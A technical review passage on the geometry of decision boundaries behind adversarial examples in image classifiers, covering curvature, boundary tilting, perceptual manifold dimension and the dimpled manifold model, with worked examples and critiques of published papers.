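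A modest bend can produce such distances. Imagine that the boundary curves around the image like part of a circle of radius $\rho$, with its nearest point at distance $r$. The centre of the circle is then $\rho - r$ from the image, and by Pythagoras a path perpendicular to the shortest one meets the circle after

$$\sqrt{\rho^2 - (\rho - r)^2} = \sqrt{2\rho r - r^2}.$$

If $\rho$ is five times $r$, the perpendicular path is only $3r$ long.

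The boundary could be close along each of fifty directions and still be far away between them. Paiton and colleagues checked this by drawing 100 random mixtures of the directions in each subspace and searching for the boundary along each mixture. As they added dimensions, the average distance rose smoothly but by less each time, with most of the growth in the first few. Occasionally the boundary was much farther away between two axes than along them. The distance varied less for adversarially trained networks.

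These averages leave out many directions because the researchers counted a crossing only if it lay within the valid pixel range. As few as 40% of the sampled directions in the standard network and 60% in the adversarially trained one met this condition. A longer path is more likely to push some pixel below 0 or above 1, so the missing crossings are probably the more distant ones, and the reported averages are probably too low. On MNIST, where most pixels are already pure black or white, around 90% of crossings fell outside the range in a six-dimensional subspace of the standard network, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the digits.

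Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated points nor the result of sharp spikes in the boundary. The evidence is good on CIFAR-10, because a better search could only bring the boundary closer along the directions found. Their "large" subspace nevertheless has only 50 of the input space's 3,072 dimensions, or 1.6%. Random noise therefore has on average only 1.6% of its squared length in that subspace, so an image can have the boundary close by in 50 perpendicular directions and still keep its classification under a lot of random noise.

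Length alone is also a poor guide to what a person would see. With the adversarially trained network, one ship image could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, while a horse image was still clearly a horse after a change of length 1.2.

### How the boundary curves

The curvature of a line at a point is one divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best there. A boundary in 3,072 dimensions has a curvature in every direction that runs along it. Let $F = f_i - f_j$ be the logit of the correct class minus that of the class on the other side, and $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives. The curvature along a unit vector $v$ that lies in the boundary is

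$$\kappa(v) = -\frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|_2}.$$

For a circle of radius $\rho$ around the origin, $F = \rho^2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$ has second derivatives of −2 and a gradient of length $2\rho$, so the curvature is $1/\rho$, as expected for a circle. The curvature is positive where the boundary bends towards the input and negative where it bends away.

The shape operator is the linear map that contains all these curvatures at a point. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along the boundary, and its eigenvalues, the principal curvatures, measure how much the boundary bends in each direction. On CIFAR-10, the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so nearly all of them would be zero. Paiton and colleagues therefore measured networks with a smoother activation function, ELU, which they say made little difference to accuracy. They used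 50 images and ten directions per image.

In both networks, the boundary points the search found had higher average curvature than points between two real test images of different classes. Curvature was also much larger within the subspaces the search found than within random ones. Most of this curvature doesn't show up along random directions, because each one mixes thousands of principal curvatures, and positive and negative ones cancel. So Fawzi and colleagues' prediction for random noise, which treats the boundary as nearly flat, is compatible with a boundary that curves strongly in the few directions an attacker would choose.

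Adversarial training flattened the boundary, more near the images than between them. The difference was largest within the search's own subspaces and smaller in random ones. A repeat with the WideResNet, limited to ten images and eight directions each, gave similar results. Training method affected both curvature and distance far more than architecture did. The experiments can't show whether flattening causes robustness, since adversarial training changed both at once.

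Near natural images, the standard network's average curvature tended to be negative, which is puzzling because a boundary that bends away from the input in every direction can't be reached by a path perpendicular to the shortest one. But every measured point also had some positive curvatures, so the later directions may follow those, or they may reach other parts of the boundary.

Paiton and colleagues present their curvature formula as a correction of earlier ones, which they tested on spheres, where the true curvature is known. For spheres of radius 1 in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, a formula that Poole and colleagues used in 2016 had an average error of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. That formula returns one curvature for each input dimension, but the surface has one fewer, and a single extra zero would produce exactly these errors. In 3,072 dimensions, an extra zero would hardly change the average. A second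 formula, from Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis, had much larger errors. As printed, it omits the step that scales the gradient to unit length.

### Which classes lie nearby

The 50 directions lead to different classes, and Paiton and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the crossings were spread over those classes. Entropy is zero if every crossing leads to the same class and highest if all classes are equally common. For ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy in eight of the ten classes, for example from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, and lowered it for birds and ships.

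The researchers infer that closeness to a class carries less information about similarity of meaning after adversarial training. Entropy is weak support for this because it measures how many classes are nearby, not whether they are sensible ones. The robust network's 50 changes are also longer, so they may reach more classes just because they go farther. In the WideResNet, entropy rose for only six classes. For cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in ResNet-50 but fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in the WideResNet.

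### How much boundary there is near the data

Curvature describes the boundary at a point. Burfitt and colleagues measure how much boundary there is in a whole region, on the theory that a more contorted surface has a larger area. They never compute the area directly. A thin layer that extends a distance $\varepsilon$ to either side of a surface has a volume of about

$$2\varepsilon \times \text{area}.$$

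For a circle of radius 1 in the plane, the layer is a ring with area $\pi(1+\varepsilon)^2 - \pi(1-\varepsilon)^2 = 4\pi\varepsilon$, which is $2\varepsilon$ times the circumference. Hermann Weyl published a general formula in 1939, in which curvature adds terms with higher powers of $\varepsilon$.

To estimate the volume of the layer, the researchers draw 100,000 random points from a region and count how many cross the boundary under a single-step attack of size $\varepsilon$. The sampling error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. The estimate is too low if the attack misses a nearby boundary, so they keep $\varepsilon$ at 0.003 or less.

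Weyl's formula uses $\ell_2$ distance and the attack uses $\ell_\infty$, but for a flat boundary in many dimensions the ratio of $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$ distance is almost constant. Burfitt and colleagues put this ratio at about 0.8, which can't be right because the $\ell_2$ distance to a boundary is never shorter than the $\ell_\infty$ distance. The correct value is about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$, or 44 for CIFAR-10. A constant factor doesn't affect their comparisons of networks with the same input size.

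The study measured small cubes around the training images and around boundary points on the straight lines between training images of different classes. Its experiments varied dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, with ten networks trained at each setting.

In convolutional networks, the amount of boundary around the training images was smallest at or just below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. On MNIST with one common optimiser, for example, the minimum came at 0.3 and the best accuracy at around 0.4. The amount of boundary between the classes generally rose with dropout. In fully connected networks, the pattern varied with the dataset and the optimiser.

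The abstract's claim that boundary volume is "inversely proportional to classification accuracy" is too strong, because the two regions gave opposite results. The measure does link the boundary's shape to ordinary test accuracy, which the distance to the nearest crossing doesn't. The experiments didn't test whether networks with less boundary near the data are also harder to attack.

### The dimension of a class region

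Salvatore and colleagues turn from the boundary to the regions it encloses. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images that the network assigns to $c$ with more than 90% confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of input dimensions. They propose that adversarial examples exist because these sets have far too many dimensions. They argue that a set extending in nearly every direction fills so much of the input space that any image is close to it.

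To sample the set for a class such as trucks, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the network's confidence in "truck", keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, until the confidence passes 90%. They then compute the participation ratio from up to a million such samples. For a standard CIFAR-10 network it is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of a single class. The nearest-neighbour estimate is at least 500, while for natural images it is about 20.

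A simple model connects dimension with distance. Salvatore and colleagues represent the class region as a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre and ask how far it is from a random point in the cube of possible images. Each coordinate of the point and of the centre has variance 1/12, so their difference has variance 1/6 per coordinate. In the $D - d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, the whole difference counts towards the squared distance. In the other $d$ directions, only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. The expected squared distance is therefore about

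$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. With $d = 20$ and the radii they chose, this gives 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random points. With $d = 3072$ it gives about 11, while their simulation gives about 50, because the formula treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. Either way the distance collapses.

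Having many dimensions brings a region close only if the region is also large. The radii in the model run from 6 to 30, in a cube whose diagonal is 55. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 would have an expected squared distance of about 468, nearly as far away as the 20-dimensional ellipsoid.

Salvatore and colleagues then tested their predictions that networks with higher robust accuracy would have class regions of lower dimension, and that those regions would be farther from random noise. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained. The participation ratio fell to about 250 in the most robust networks, and the squared distance from the starting noise rose from nearly zero to about 600 as the dimension fell. The relation is looser for individual classes. In one network with a robust accuracy of 43%, the participation ratio ranged from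 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and the value for frogs was almost that of a network with no robustness.

### How much of the dimension comes from the starting noise

By the usual mathematical definition, each of these class regions has all 3,072 dimensions, because a network that is 95% confident in an image remains more than 90% confident after a small enough change in any direction. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread, and that spread depends on how the researchers obtained the samples.

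Uniform noise spreads equally in all directions. A million samples of it, with no network involved, would have a measured participation ratio of about

$$\frac{D}{1 + D/N} = \frac{3072}{1 + 3072/1{,}000{,}000} \approx 3{,}063.$$

The standard network's score was about 3,060. A tiny change to the input is enough to make such a network confident in almost any class, so the search barely moves and the samples are still essentially the starting noise. In the most robust networks, the search has to travel a squared distance of about 600, compared with a total variance of $3072/12 = 256$ for the noise. The search therefore replaces the starting noise, and the spread of the samples begins to reflect the network.

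The link between dimension and robustness could therefore arise from distance alone. If the search has to travel farther in robust networks, the participation ratio will tend to fall even if the regions have the same shape. The two predictions would then be largely the same prediction. The fixed 90% confidence threshold adds to the problem because robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident in test images that they classify correctly. Most real photographs of trucks would therefore fall outside a robust network's truck region, whereas standard networks reach the threshold easily.

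Salvatore and colleagues tested CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption, on captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and on a meaningless string of random letters. The participation ratio exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528 in both cases. They take this as further evidence that the regions are far too large, but the ratio would also be nearly the same for any caption if the samples had kept the spread of their starting noise.

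A better control would start the search from natural images of other classes. For a standard network, the samples would be photographs with a little static added, and their participation ratio would presumably be close to 10, compared with 3,060 for the same network and class region when the search started from noise. Salvatore and colleagues did run this search, with trucks as the target. Across networks, the distances correlated strongly with those from random noise and were slightly shorter, which supports their claim about distance. They didn't report the dimension of those samples.

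## Boundaries tilted along directions of low variance

A good classifier puts nearly every natural image on the correct side of its boundary, yet the boundary passes very close to nearly all of them. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) suggested in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that adversarial examples occupy pockets of input space. These pockets would be so improbable that a test set almost never contains a point from one, but also "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that every image has one next to it.

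Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned this analogy into a classifier that labels an irrational number by its sign and a rational number by the opposite of its sign. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier is always right in practice, even though every number has adversarial examples arbitrarily close to it. But the only explanation offered for why training would produce such a rule is Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that deep networks are highly nonlinear. Paiton and colleagues' later measurements along 50 perpendicular directions are also evidence against pockets.

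### The linear explanation

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) blamed the opposite property, arguing that networks behave too much like linear functions. Take a linear score $w \cdot x$ with $n$ inputs, whose weights have an average absolute value of $m$. If an attacker moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$. This rise grows with the number of inputs, even though each input moves by only $\epsilon$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 can raise the score by about $96m$. The success of the single-step sign attack on deep networks seemed to confirm the argument.

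Tanay and Griffin objected that the score also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio between the two need not change. To test this, they trained a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the linear boundary with the widest gap between the classes, to tell MNIST 3s from 7s. They did this first at the usual 28 by 28 pixels and then on the same digits enlarged to 200 by 200 by interpolation. Both versions had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took changes of length 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. Spread evenly over the image, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, even though the larger images have 51 times as many dimensions.

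The experiment shows that having many dimensions is not enough to cause adversarial examples. It doesn't cover every case, because an interpolated pixel carries as much information about the digit as its neighbours. Extra pixels with a weaker signal could still bring the boundary closer, to the extent that the classifier relied on them.

Their next counterexample is a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images per class, the SVM had weights near zero on the left half and equal weights on the right half. For an image whose right half is black, the smallest change that reaches the boundary turns that half grey and has length $0.5\sqrt{5000} \approx 35$. Doubling the change turns it white, which produces a real member of the other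 class.

Tanay and Griffin also questioned whether linear classifiers and deep networks have the same weakness. The changes that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet are invisible and look like static. Ilyas and colleagues add that some adversarial examples violate the local linearity that the explanation depends on, and that less linear classifiers have not been more robust.

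### A boundary that leans over the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, boundary tilting, starts from the data manifold. If the data are dots on a sheet of paper, the boundary is a second sheet that cuts through the first along a line between the two classes. The second sheet can stand upright or lean until it almost lies on the first without changing that line. When it leans that far, every dot is close to it.

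A two-dimensional example shows how little accuracy a tilt can cost. Suppose the first coordinate is exactly 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while the second is pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. A classifier with weights $(1, 0)$ ignores the noise. Its boundary is 1 unit from each class mean. Now change the weights to $(1, 10)$. For an input from the positive class the score is

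$$x_1 + 10x_2 = 1 + 10x_2,$$

and the classifier makes a mistake only if $x_2$ is below −0.1, ten standard deviations from its mean. That happens about once in $10^{23}$ inputs. The distance from the class mean to the boundary has meanwhile fallen to $1/\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2} \approx 0.0995$. Steeper tilts eventually cost accuracy:

| Weights | Distance from class mean | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
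| (1, 10) | 0.0995 | about $8 \times 10^{-24}$ |
| (1, 25) | 0.040 | 0.003% |
| (1, 50) | 0.020 | 2.3% |

With weights $(1, 10)$, the shortest path from $(1, 0)$ to the decision boundary ends at about $(0.990, -0.099)$, where neither class has any data. Nearly all of the change is in the second coordinate.

Tanay and Griffin derived a general formula for the share of inputs that change sides when a boundary tilts. They assumed that the data form a single normally distributed cloud centred on the boundary, with variance $v_z$ along the direction of the tilt and $v$ across it. When the boundary's angle of tilt goes from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, the share is

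$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\left(\sqrt{\frac{v_z}{v}}\,\tan\theta_1\right)\right].$$

The formula stretches the narrow direction until the cloud is round. In a round cloud, the share of points between two lines through the centre is the angle between the lines divided by $\pi$. If $v_z$ is a millionth of $v$, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes the classification of only 0.2% of the inputs.

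### Measuring the tilt

Tanay and Griffin measure the tilt of a linear classifier's boundary relative to the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an input to the class whose mean is closer. The nearest-centroid boundary perpendicularly bisects the segment between the two class means. The deviation angle $\delta$ of any other linear classifier is the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier.

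They also defined adversarial strength, using mirror images. The mirror image $m(x)$ of an input $x$ lies at the same distance on the other side of the boundary. By their strict definition, a classifier has no adversarial examples if the mirror images of each class are exactly the other class, as in the half-noise problem. For classes with means $i$ and $j$, the strength of the adversarial examples against the first class is

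$$s = \arctan\left(\frac{\|j - m(i)\|}{\|i - m(i)\|}\right).$$

The strength is 0 when the mirror image of one mean is the other mean, and it approaches 90° as the boundary approaches $i$. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, the strength equals the deviation angle, and each mean is at a distance of

$$D\cos\delta$$

from the boundary, where $D$ is half the distance between the means. In the example with weights $(1, 10)$, the mirror image of $(1, 0)$ is about $(0.980, -0.198)$. It lies 1.990 from the other mean and 0.199 from its own, so the strength is $\arctan 10 \approx 84.3°$.

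The deviation angle doesn't show whether the tilt is useful, so Tanay and Griffin compared it with the error rate and distinguished three types of adversarial example:

- Type 0 affects the nearest-centroid classifier itself. No linear boundary does better on their measure.
- Type 1 affects classifiers that deviate from it by no more than the most accurate linear classifier does. (If several are equally accurate, the least tilted one counts.) Here the tilt can be the price of higher accuracy.
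- Type 2 affects classifiers that deviate by more than that. A less tilted boundary would be at least as accurate, so the extra tilt gains nothing.

The adversarial examples for weights $(1, 10)$ are of type 2, because the weights $(1, 0)$ already give perfect accuracy.

### How training produces a tilt

The weights $(1, 10)$ were chosen by hand, and nothing in an SVM's training would favor them. To see when training does tilt a boundary, Tanay and Griffin went back to the half-noise images and replaced 5% of them with completely random ones. No classifier can do better than chance on the random images, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%.

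One SVM was trained with regularisation, a penalty that lets it leave some training images on the wrong side in exchange for a wider gap. It misclassified 2.2% of the training images and had a deviation angle of about 3°. A second SVM, trained without regularisation, had to classify every training image correctly. It could do so in 10,000 dimensions by using accidental patterns of noise to separate the few hundred random images. Its training error was 0% and its deviation angle was about 87°. If its boundary still passes near the midpoint, an average image is less than 2 units from it instead of about 35. Although this classifier was linear, the changes that fooled it were barely visible and looked like static, as they do for GoogLeNet.

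Tanay and Griffin trained an SVM on MNIST 3s and 7s at seven regularisation strengths. The deviation angle rose from about 4° with the strongest regularisation to about 83° with the weakest, and the test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. With the three weakest settings, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, and the weights shifted towards directions in which the digits vary little. The weights never shifted into directions with no variation, because an SVM can't separate two training images along a direction in which they are identical.

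These results led Tanay and Griffin to hypothesise that adversarial examples for deep networks are also of type 2 and come from overfitting. They knew of no way to regularise a deep network well enough to test this. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found that generic methods such as dropout, pretraining and averaging several models do little to reduce networks' vulnerability. Their finding does not rule out the hypothesis, because Tanay and Griffin showed that even for an SVM, regularisation prevents a tilt only if it works directly on pixel values.

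To demonstrate this, Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, which makes it easier for the SVM to rely on pixels that hardly vary. The deviation angle rose to about 86°, and the test error fell to 1.2%. PCA whitening, which equalises the variance along the perpendicular axes of the data, gave an angle of about 90° and a test error of 1.5%, with adversarial changes as short as $10^{-18}$. They trace these tiny changes to rounding errors in directions that should have had no variance. But they also report that both kinds of rescaling slightly improved performance. This is a problem for them, because if overfitting fully explained the tilt, the more tilted boundaries should have done worse on new digits.

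### When the tilt carries signal

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that the linear explanation and the explanation by off-manifold inputs both assume a flaw in the network or its training. Ilyas and colleagues built a model in which a tilted boundary is the correct answer. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input follows a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variances of the coordinates and the covariances between them. The learner estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ by maximum likelihood and then predicts the sign of

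$$x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

If the coordinates are independent, the weight on each one is its mean divided by its variance. A coordinate that differs only slightly between the classes can therefore get a large weight if its variance is small enough.

Take means of $\pm(1, 0.1)$ and standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The second coordinate differs little between the classes, but each class mean is ten standard deviations from zero. The optimal weights are

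$$\left(\frac{1}{1^2},\ \frac{0.1}{0.01^2}\right) = (1, 1000).$$

The class means lie $\sqrt{1^2 + 10^2} \approx 10.05$ standard deviations from the boundary as measured by the score, so errors practically never occur. The ordinary distance from a class mean to the boundary is only

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 1000 \times 0.1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1000^2}} \approx 0.101.$$

The nearest-centroid classifier uses the means as weights, $(1, 0.1)$. Its boundary is about 1.005 from each mean, ten times as far. But the classifier relies almost entirely on the noisy first coordinate, and its accuracy is only 84%.

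The optimal boundary has a deviation angle of 84.2°, almost the same as the 84.3° of the tilt without signal, and the distances, 0.101 and 0.0995, are also nearly equal. The two cases differ in where an attack ends up. In the earlier example, crossing the boundary and going the same distance again led to a point some 20 standard deviations from anything in either class. Here, a change of 0.2 takes the mean $(1, 0.1)$ to about $(1, -0.1)$. The second coordinate is now typical of the other class, and the first is two standard deviations from that class's mean, which is unusual but not extraordinary. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, these adversarial examples are of type 1, and they noted that nothing in theory limits how strong this type can be.

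Ilyas and colleagues' Theorem 1 describes the vulnerability of the standard learner in terms of two ways to measure distance. The attacker pays for $\ell_2$ length, while the learner in effect measures in standard deviations, and a step along a narrow direction is short by the first measure and long by the second. In the theorem, the attacker maximises the loss minus a penalty for the length of the change. (The printed statement penalises the length, but the proof uses its square.) With a penalty of strength $C$ and variances $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$ along the perpendicular axes of the data, the attack raises the loss by

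$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_k}{C\sigma_k - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right].$$

In the worked example, the variances along the two axes are 1 and 0.0001. With $C = 20{,}000$, the first axis adds 0.0001 to the loss and the second adds 3. If the same total variance were spread equally over both axes, the loss would increase by only 0.0004 in total. For a given total variance, an equal spread is always the least vulnerable.

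The formula doesn't contain the mean $\mu$, so a narrow direction raises the loss by the same amount whether it separates the classes perfectly or is pure noise. This is because the loss measures how badly an input fits its own class, not whether the classifier misclassifies it. The link between vulnerability and useful features therefore comes from the classifier's weights rather than the theorem alone, since the weights are zero for an independent coordinate whose mean is the same in both classes.

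### How robust training reduces the tilt

Theorem 2 of Ilyas and colleagues describes what the learner estimates if an attacker perturbs its training inputs. The mean stays correct, but the covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has equal variance in every direction, and $\lambda$ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. The formula is easier to read one axis at a time. A true standard deviation $s$ turns into

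$$s_r = \frac{s + \sqrt{s^2 + 4/\lambda}}{2}.$$

At $\lambda = 100$, a standard deviation of 1 rises to 1.01, while one of 0.01 rises to 0.105, ten times its true value. The attack has made the precise coordinate look unreliable, so the learner gives it less weight. Applied to the worked example, the theorem gives the following results:

| Typical length of attack | Learned standard deviations | Weights, scaled | Accuracy without attack | Distance from class mean |
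|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.01 | (1, 1000) | almost 100% | 0.10 |
| 0.027 | 1.00, 0.037 | (1, 73) | almost 100% | 0.11 |
| 0.096 | 1.01, 0.105 | (1, 9.2) | 97.2% | 0.21 |
| 0.32 | 1.09, 0.32 | (1, 1.15) | 86.8% | 0.73 |

As the attack grows further, the learned covariance approaches a multiple of the identity, and the boundary approaches that of the nearest-centroid classifier. The learner moves the boundary away from the data by no longer relying on a measurement that was almost never wrong.

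The theorem holds for a slightly simplified attacker, who stretches the data along each axis by a fixed factor and respects the length limit only on average. The simplified and the original problem become the same as the number of dimensions grows, so the two-dimensional figures are an illustration. (A further theorem, about the direction of the gradient, belongs with the discussion of why robust gradients make sense to people.)

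In some problems of this kind, a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which many boundaries are perfectly accurate and one of them is also robust. Standard training still produces a fragile boundary on these data, and only robust training finds the robust one.

### The dimpled manifold model

Tanay and Griffin worked out their theory for flat boundaries. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed a version for deep networks, in which the boundary lies almost flat against the whole data manifold. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had already modelled each class as its own low-dimensional manifold in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), and Shamir and colleagues credit them with a geometric argument that adversarial examples leave the manifold. The dimpled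 manifold model adds an account of how the boundary comes to lie against the manifold during training.

If the data form a horizontal sheet of red and blue clusters and the initial boundary passes above it, the red clusters are on the wrong side. Training then pushes the boundary down above the red clusters but not above the blue ones. Where the boundary starts below the sheet, the blue clusters are on the wrong side and training pushes it up. Both pushes move the boundary towards the sheet, in what Shamir and colleagues call the clinging phase, which they expect to be fast. In the slower dimpling phase, the boundary develops shallow bumps that pass below the red clusters and above the blue ones.

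Shallow dimples are enough if the network's scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold, and the same steepness makes adversarial examples close to the original inputs. A perturbation perpendicular to the manifold also need not resemble the target class, which would explain why it looks like static. On this account, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, so the boundary has to bend more sharply between neighbouring clusters. Shamir and colleagues suggest that it may then miss some small clusters, which would reduce accuracy.

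Both phases were directly visible in networks with one hidden layer, trained on points along a line in the plane or on a flat sheet in a cube. The second result may depend on the sheet's height, which is worth checking. The sheet lay at height 0.5, so the third coordinate was a constant that training could use like an extra bias term. At height 0, training would change the weights on that coordinate only by shrinking them through weight decay, and the boundary might not cling to the sheet in the same way.

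For a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further, which fits the theoretical model. In Mickisch and colleagues' smaller network on Fashion-MNIST, the distance rose in the first epoch instead, so the order of events may depend on the network or the data.

### On and off the manifold

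Shamir and colleagues estimated the directions of the manifold at each image to find out which way adversarial perturbations point. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. Small changes to these numbers produce small changes in the rebuilt image, and those changes span the estimated manifold directions. They estimated 16 directions for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet, using only two classes from each of the last two datasets.

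They then split PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. Converting their length ratios into shares of squared length allows a comparison with chance:

| Dataset | On-manifold share of a random direction | On-manifold share of the perturbation | Effect of the on-manifold part on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0% | 7.4% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 4% |
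| ImageNet | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2% |

The perturbations are nearly perpendicular to the manifold, but so is a random direction. They point off the manifold more than chance would predict only on CIFAR-10, and the difference there is small. The last column, which Shamir and colleagues present as further evidence, adds little. If the logits are roughly linear and the perturbation follows the gradient, the on-manifold part's share of the effect must equal its share of the squared length.

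Attacks restricted to one set of directions give similar results. PGD restricted to directions along the manifold needed changes 3.6 times as long as unrestricted PGD on MNIST, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet. Restricting it to off-manifold directions made the changes only 1% to 3% longer. The previous section's rule for a flat boundary and a random subspace of $m$ out of $d$ dimensions, $\sqrt{d/m}$, predicts factors of 7, 4.9 and 6.5 for the on-manifold attack. So a boundary whose orientation is unrelated to the manifold would produce similar factors.

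Near-random gradients are still a notable result, because natural images differ from one another mainly along the manifold, and one might have expected a trained network to respond mostly to those directions. But they don't establish the dimpled manifold model, in which training builds up steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold. Near-random gradients would also appear if the network started out sensitive in all directions and training never removed the unnecessary sensitivity.

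The estimate of the manifold is itself coarse. On CIFAR-10, the rebuilt images were on average 7.88 away from the originals, while the adversarial examples were only 0.30 away. The directions therefore come from a point about 26 times as far from the image as the boundary is. (The reconstruction error that Shamir and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper implies a distance of about 0.55, which is still greater than 0.30.)

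The pictures are more persuasive evidence than the ratios. When a perturbation changed the prediction from 8 to 2, its on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the two loops. When another changed the prediction from plane to ship, its on-manifold part coloured the ground blue, like the sea. An autoencoder's directions would make almost any change look somewhat like part of an image, but they wouldn't make it resemble the target class. The gradients of a standard network therefore contain some information that people can recognise, along with a much larger component that they can't. On ImageNet, even the on-manifold attacks were too small to change an image's appearance noticeably.

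Shamir and colleagues leave transfer between separately trained models as an open problem. Two boundaries that lie close to the same manifold could still have their dimples on opposite sides of it, and their account doesn't explain why the same perturbation should cross both in the same direction. They hope that the common shape of the manifold will explain this. If the direction carried real information about the class, that would be a reason to expect two networks to share it.

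### Overfitting or signal

Shamir and colleagues see their model as compatible with that of Ilyas and colleagues and associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a non-robust feature predicts the label on natural images, so natural images must vary along it. The association makes sense only if "off-manifold" means "along directions that the autoencoder left out", and those may hold a lot of information. In the example with means $\pm(1, 0.1)$, an autoencoder that could keep only one number would keep something close to the first coordinate, which varies most, and discard most of the second. An attack on the second coordinate would then count as off-manifold, even though that coordinate alone identifies the class almost without error.

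A tilt can be useful even if the class averages are equal along its direction, so comparing those averages isn't enough either. Suppose the first coordinate is the label, 1 or −1, plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the second is the same noise divided by 100. The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so it predicts nothing by itself. But $x_1 - 100x_2$ equals the label exactly, because the noise cancels. The boundary $x_1 - 100x_2 = 0$ is 0.01 from each class mean, and all of its tilt serves to cancel the noise.

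Robust training makes a boundary less tilted whether the tilt came from overfitting or carried signal, so its success doesn't show which explanation is right. Its effect on accuracy is more informative, because removing the tilt should lower accuracy on new images if the tilt carried signal but not if it came from overfitting. Bunzel measured a loss of accuracy in robust CIFAR-10 networks, which suggests that the tilt carried signal. This evidence is not conclusive, since deeper dimples would also make a network harder to train, which could lower its accuracy.

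Tanay and Griffin's distinction between type 1 and type 2 is useful, but applying it requires comparing a classifier with the most accurate one possible, which nobody has for photographs. The distance to the boundary, its angle and its position relative to the manifold can all be the same whether the tilt comes from overfitting or real signal. A direct test has to show whether the patterns in adversarial perturbations predict the labels of images not used in training, and Ilyas and colleagues designed their experiments with relabelled images to do this.

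## Which image features bring the boundary close

A classifier that relies on fine texture should be easy to fool with small changes to texture and hard to fool with changes to anything else. Researchers can test this by confining an attack to a chosen set of directions and measuring how long the change then has to be. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020), in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, define the minimal adversarial perturbation within a subspace $S$ as

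$$\delta_S(x) = \arg\min_{\delta \in S} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\delta) \neq F(x),$$

where $F(x)$ is the class that the network assigns to $x$. The length of $\delta_S(x)$ is the distance to the boundary within $S$.

For a flat boundary, this distance is $|w \cdot x + b|$ divided by the length of the part of $w$ that lies in $S$. In this report's first example, with $w = (3, 4)$, the boundary was 4 units away. An attacker who may change only the first coordinate needs $20/3 \approx 6.67$ units, and one limited to the second needs $20/4 = 5$. Dividing 4 by each of these distances and squaring gives 0.36 and 0.64, the two coordinates' shares of the classifier's sensitivity, measured by squared weight. If restricting changes to a subspace makes the boundary ten times as far away, that subspace therefore holds only 1% of the sensitivity.

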